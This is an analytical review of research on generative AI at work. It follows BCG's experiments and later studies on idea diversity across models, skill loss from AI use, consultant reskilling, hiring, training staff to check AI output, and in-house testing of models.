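Terwiesch and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the loss of diversity. They had a language model rephrase all 400 product ideas, which should remove most differences in style, and 80% to 90% of the gap in diversity between the students and GPT-4 remained. AI ideas were also less diverse in all three earlier studies they reanalysed. The gap was tiny when GPT-3 listed unusual uses for everyday objects, with an average similarity of 0.19 for its ideas and 0.17 for people's. It was much wider when GPT-4 identified problems that a business built on reuse and recycling could solve, with 0.45 to 0.64 for GPT-4 and 0.25 for people.

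Most of these studies compared AI with people, whereas the BCG experiment looked at people using AI. A 2025 reanalysis by Meincke and colleagues, which Terwiesch and colleagues cite, is a closer match. It found a similar loss of diversity in the ideas of people who had used ChatGPT for everyday creative problems, such as thinking of a gift.

The study's raters found the students' ideas slightly more novel than GPT-4's, by about four percentage points. But the student ideas least like anything GPT-4 had suggested tended to interest buyers less. Of the 40 ideas that buyers liked most, 35 came from GPT-4. Still, students and GPT-4 produced equal numbers of ideas above the median for both novelty and buyer interest. Human-only brainstorming therefore seems more useful to a company that wants something unusual than to one that just wants a product that will sell.

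Terwiesch and colleagues then tested whether other models would do better. They generated 2,000 ideas with each one and scored a random 100.

| Source of ideas | Release date | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| MBA students | – | 0.773 |
| Equal mix of four companies' models | – | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 0.756 |
| Gemini Pro 2.0 | February 2025 | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 0.752 |
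| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | June 2024 | 0.682 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.679 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.585 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 0.495 |

Much of the loss of diversity that BCG warned about may therefore have been specific to the GPT-4 of early 2023, although progress since then was uneven. The o3-mini model did worst because it repeatedly proposed desk organisers. Mixing ideas from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude produced a set whose diversity was statistically indistinguishable from that of the students' ideas. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had suggested using several models, before anyone had tested this on these ideas. The mix was barely more diverse than GPT-4 Turbo alone, so its main benefit may be that a company doesn't have to find out which model produces repetitive ideas.

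Better prompts also made the ideas more diverse. In tests with GPT-4o, Terwiesch and colleagues increased diversity by telling the model to draft short ideas first and then revise them to differ more from one another. Giving the model random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, or random design constraints, such as a product that must fold flat into an envelope, also helped. Adding a random Shakespeare sonnet to the prompt helped much less, which suggests that the added material has to be relevant to the product. Diversity also improved when the model generated more ideas. As the number grew from 100 to 1,000, the AI ideas covered almost as wide a range as the students' ideas, though the AI still had trouble reaching some areas that people had explored.

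In one of the most successful methods, the researchers gave GPT-4o the students' ideas and asked it to solve the same problems in different ways. This is more specific than BCG's advice to run two kinds of brainstorming side by side, because people choose the problems and the AI proposes the solutions. The models in the table are all well behind those available in late 2026, so a company would need to repeat the comparison with the model it uses now. It could do that cheaply by asking the model the same question 100 times and counting the different ideas.

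## The advice on experimentation, reskilling and hiring

The rest of the BCG report is advice on staffing, experimentation and data, and the experiment tested very little of it. Candelon and colleagues relied on interviews, job advertisements and their own experience with clients. Later studies, including one by BCG, are a better guide to which advice to follow.

### Whether heavy use weakens skills

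Roughly 70% of interviewed participants feared that GPT-4 could dull their creativity. One compared this to drivers who can't find their way without GPS, and another said it had already happened to them during the experiment. The text of the report doesn't give the sample size. The figure measures only how many people were worried, because a slow decline can't be observed in an afternoon.

Studies of people's creativity after they stop using AI have had mixed results. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had 61 students do two creative tasks a day for a week, and a randomly chosen half used ChatGPT on five of those days. When these students worked alone on day 7 and day 30, they had lost the boost from ChatGPT but were no less creative than the control group. Their ideas were still more alike, with an average similarity of 0.39 on day 30, against 0.33 for the control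 group.

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports two short experiments with 1,100 people in total. In the first, people thought of unusual uses for objects such as a tyre. Those who had practised with ready-made ideas from GPT-4o were about as original afterwards as those who had practised alone, but those who had practised with its advice on how to come up with ideas were less original. In the second, people looked for a word that links three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". Once the help stopped, people GPT-4o had coached scored about 11 percentage points lower than people who had never had any help. Telling staff to use AI as a coach may therefore not protect their creativity.

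There is more evidence of harm to other skills. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people 12 fraction problems, let a random group use GPT-5, and then took GPT-5 away for three more problems. The GPT-5 group solved 57% of the last three and the control group 74%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12, and weak participants could avoid exclusion by copying GPT-5's answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment and screened people beforehand, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

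In the repeat, people who said they had mainly asked GPT-5 for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. Participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Pay didn't depend on getting answers right, so some of the drop may reflect lost patience more than lost ability.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews evidence that AI can hurt learning and evidence that it can help. In one study, professional software engineers who used AI while learning a new code library scored 17% lower on a quiz than those who learned without it. In another, with 211 participants, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and most of the gain remained a week later. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding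 skills across the population.

Most of these people were learning or practising basic skills, whereas the consultants feared losing a professional ability they already had. The closest evidence for that kind of loss is a study, cited in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), of doctors who examine the bowel for growths that can become cancerous. After the doctors began using AI in some examinations, their detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed too, and the AI was not a chatbot. The evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill is stronger than the evidence that it takes away a skill they already have.

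### BCG's own test of reskilling

In spring 2024 BCG tested whether its consultants could use ChatGPT to do data science, which was outside their normal work. Sack and colleagues presented the results to business readers, and *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, gave the academic account. The two share most of their authors, including Krayer and Candelon. BCG paid Wiles as a consultant during the experiment. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, helped design the tasks and employed one of the co-authors.

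The organisers randomly split 986 consultants into two equal groups, of whom 487 people finished. One group got ChatGPT with GPT-4 and 15 to 20 minutes of training in prompting. The control group got training in using Google and websites such as the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. Each person did two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each:

- **Coding:** write Python code to clean and merge two sets of sales data.
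- **Statistics:** check and correct ChatGPT's analysis of who takes out a mortgage.
- **Prediction:** use past international football matches to build a model for an investment strategy.

ChatGPT on its own would get all three tasks wrong. For comparison, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI. The table shows how far each group's average fell below theirs.

| Task | With ChatGPT | Without ChatGPT | Gain from ChatGPT |
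|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 14 points below | 63 points below | 49 points |
| Statistics | 12 points below | 32 points below | 20 points |
| Prediction | 26 points below | 43 points below | 17 points |

The prediction gain is the least certain. Wiles and colleagues report it as 17 points in one place and 18 in another, while BCG's *Pushing GenAI's Limits to Expand Capabilities* (2024), a newsletter signed by the chief executive, reports 13 points.

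The gains are large, but the coding score is the share of steps done correctly. A fully correct answer required ten correct steps, which only five of the 167 ChatGPT users who submitted coding work achieved, and nobody in the control group did. A company that needed an accurate list of its top customers would still need someone to check the work.

Afterwards, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the ChatGPT group did no better than the control group. Sack and colleagues conclude that participants were "reskilled" only while they had the tool. They add that people who had done the coding task scored the same as people who hadn't. This suggests that a single 90-minute task taught anyone very little, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT got in the way of learning. Participants also didn't know there would be a test. A company can use ChatGPT to widen what its staff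 can do, but shouldn't count that as training.

### Which skills to seek and whom to hire

In its 2023 report, BCG asks executives which human capabilities they will need, and acknowledges that the answer isn't obvious. It gives the example of the "prompt engineer", a specialist in writing instructions for AI. Demand for prompt engineers was nearly seven times higher in the second quarter of 2023 than in the first, according to BCG's analysis of job advertisements collected by the data company Lightcast.

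The sevenfold rise started from almost nothing, so it could still be a small number of jobs, and Candelon and colleagues don't say how many there were. GPT-4 came out about two weeks before the end of the first quarter, and the report describes prompt engineering as a job that hadn't existed a year earlier. The data stop on 24 August 2023, so they can't show whether the job lasted. Candelon and colleagues also warned that companies might stop needing prompt engineers once AI could break down problems on its own. The example supports their point that needs change quickly, but it is a poor reason to build a career or a department around prompting.

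By 2024, BCG was recommending an "engineering mindset", the habit of breaking a problem into checkable parts. Its evidence was that ChatGPT users with moderate coding experience scored 10 to 20 points higher than novices on all three data science tasks, including one that needed no code. But experienced coders without ChatGPT also did better on the coding and statistics tasks, so coders may have scored higher because they knew more about data. Nobody measured the mindset or tested whether teaching it helps.

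On hiring, the 2023 report suggests that raw talent may matter less when everyone has AI, and that some people with weaker skills may outperform others because they work well with it. The first idea relies on the doubtful finding that GPT-4 narrowed the gap between more and less skilled people. The second is plausible, but Candelon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has clearly identified which traits to look for. In *Fortune*, Candelon and colleagues proposed hiring people who can supervise AI and tell when it has reached its limits.

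Sack and colleagues later advised recruiters to let candidates use AI in interviews. This makes sense if the job will involve AI, but it could hide what a candidate can do alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found in a logic-puzzle experiment that people's results with AI overstated how well they later did without it. A recruiter who needs someone to catch the AI's mistakes should also set a task without AI.

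There is also little sign that employers who adopted AI early wanted less able people. *Generative AI Adoption and Higher Order Skills*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, covers job advertisements from 378 US companies between 2021 and 2023. Requirements for cognitive skills were 36.7% higher in jobs that explicitly involved tools such as ChatGPT. Companies may have introduced the tools in demanding jobs first, so this comparison doesn't prove that AI raised the requirements.

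### Training people to oversee AI

Half an hour of training had failed to prevent errors on the business case, so Candelon and colleagues concluded that training should directly address the biases that make people rely on AI too much. They hadn't tested such training, and it may be hard to get right. In the 2024 experiment, ChatGPT users were worse than the control group at judging what it could do, even after training and hours of practice. They gave it a 5 to 10 percentage point higher chance of solving four problems that it couldn't, such as picking the best move in noughts and crosses. Still, people who had overrated ChatGPT before the experiment gained only slightly less from using it, so misjudging its limits in general doesn't always stop people benefiting from it.

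In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) analysed how the 244 consultants with GPT-4 in the 2023 experiment tackled the business case. They classed 60% as cyborgs, who worked with GPT-4 throughout, 14% as centaurs, who used it only for chosen parts, and 27% as "self-automators", who handed over nearly everything (percentages are rounded). Of the self-automators, 44% submitted GPT-4's output unchanged, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*.

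Centaurs picked the right brand most often. The 2026 article also states that centaurs deepened their business expertise, cyborgs became better at using AI, and self-automators did neither. The evidence for accuracy is much better than the evidence for learning, which seems to come from chat logs and interviews. In *3 ways to use AI*, Walsh gives the example that a centaur might ask for the formula for compound annual growth. Someone who asks for a formula may use it once and forget it. An hour is also very little time to gain or lose expertise.

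Consultants chose their own style, so stronger analysts may have been more likely to work as centaurs. According to the article, participants did not receive different instructions on how to work with AI. This is hard to reconcile with the original design, in which only about half of them received training in using GPT-4. That training may have influenced the style they adopted.

Candelon's advice had changed by 2026. That year's article warns companies not to judge engagement by how much people edit, whereas the 2023 "final draft" advice relied on that kind of measure.

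The 2023 report raises but does not solve a harder problem, which is how people can oversee work they never learned to do. Rousse and Scapini describe the same problem and argue that people can develop a new kind of expertise in directing AI, but their argument is theoretical. In the 2024 statistics task, consultants with ChatGPT came within 12 points of data scientists at checking an AI-generated analysis, which suggests that people can sometimes oversee work beyond their own skills if they have AI to help. The consultants did worse on prediction, where both they and ChatGPT were weak.

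In 2024, BCG recommended that generalists have access to experts and have their work reviewed regularly. This is sensible, but it only works while there are enough experts. If juniors give AI the tasks that experts once learned from, a company may later run short of reviewers. Sack and colleagues recommend protected time for learning, and the studies of lost learning suggest that some of it should be spent working without AI.

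### The "generative AI lab"

Candelon and colleagues argue that companies can't predict which tasks AI will soon do well, so they should keep testing it. In the "generative AI lab" from their *Fortune* article, each division would test whether the AI's output on its own tasks is good enough and whether human work improves it, and would repeat the tests whenever the models changed.

The report gives two examples of how quickly the frontier can move. GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th percentile on the US bar exam for lawyers, and GPT-4, released months later, scored near the 90th. But GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 98% in March 2023 to 2% in July. This second example is weaker than it looks, because a model that had lost the ability and was guessing whether a number was prime should get about half right. A score of 2% suggests that GPT-4 had switched to giving the opposite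 answer nearly every time. The example does show that a supplier can change a model's behaviour without the customer noticing, which is a good reason to test again.

BCG designed the business case so that the GPT-4 of April 2023 would get it wrong, so the 23% loss is weak evidence of how people would do with today's models. But better models don't necessarily have a smoother frontier. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, illustrates this with a bridge that has safe spans of 2 metres and dangerous spans of 8. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing covers 80% of the distance on the long ones. Doubling the number of supports cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the bridge safer, but the person still covers 80% of the distance on the longer, weaker spans.

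This is a theoretical model, and the constant 80% follows from the assumption that improvements shrink every gap in the same proportion. A supplier that worked on an AI model's worst failures could do better. A company still can't tell from a high average score how well the AI model will do on the company's own work. Gans also finds that users are slow to learn where an AI model is reliable when tasks vary in many ways. This finding and the overconfidence in BCG's 2024 experiment together favour organised testing over leaving staff to find the limits themselves.

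A lab should also compare people working with AI to people working without it. The two questions in *Fortune* leave out this comparison, even though BCG used it to discover the harm in the business case. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested models both on doing seven work tasks and on helping a worker do them. The model that was best at doing the work was not the best at helping on five of the seven tasks. On three tasks, the worker did best with no help. A company that picks the model with the best output may therefore not get the one that helps its workers most.

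Such comparisons need more people than the proposal implies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the one on the business case, a company would need nearly 80 people in each group. Most departments don't have 160 people who can do the same task. These departments could instead run the model many times on past work with known answers, and save trials with staff for tasks where mistakes are expensive. Candelon and colleagues give no evidence that companies with AI labs do better than others, but this kind of testing is cheap compared with the mistakes it could prevent.

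### The case for company data

Candelon and colleagues also argue that rivals who use the same AI for the same tasks will become more alike, as the participants did. To stand out, they write, a company should fine-tune a model by training it further on large amounts of its own high-quality data. They add that many companies lack the systems to do this, and recommend building up their data engineering.

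The experiment tested neither part of this argument. It compared individuals at one firm, all using the same general version of GPT-4, and did not measure competition between companies. Convergence is plausible where companies sell something AI can largely produce, such as advertising copy. But companies also differ in their customers, costs and reputations, and using the same chatbot doesn't remove those differences. If the concern is that everyone will have the same ideas, later work on idea diversity showed that using several models or better prompts may be an easier remedy.

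In *Fortune*, Candelon and colleagues made a broader argument. They recommended that companies use any data their rivals lack, and suggested that smaller companies pool their data to compete with a dominant one. The broader argument is easier to defend because a company can use its data without fine-tuning, by giving a general model its documents along with each question.

Having the data isn't enough, though. In the business case, GPT-4 had the fictitious company's financial results and private interview notes, and still recommended the wrong brand. Fine-tuning might have helped, but the experiment didn't test it. Before paying for a large data programme, a company could test three versions of the model on past decisions whose outcomes it knows: the general model alone, the same model with the relevant documents, and a small fine-tuned one.
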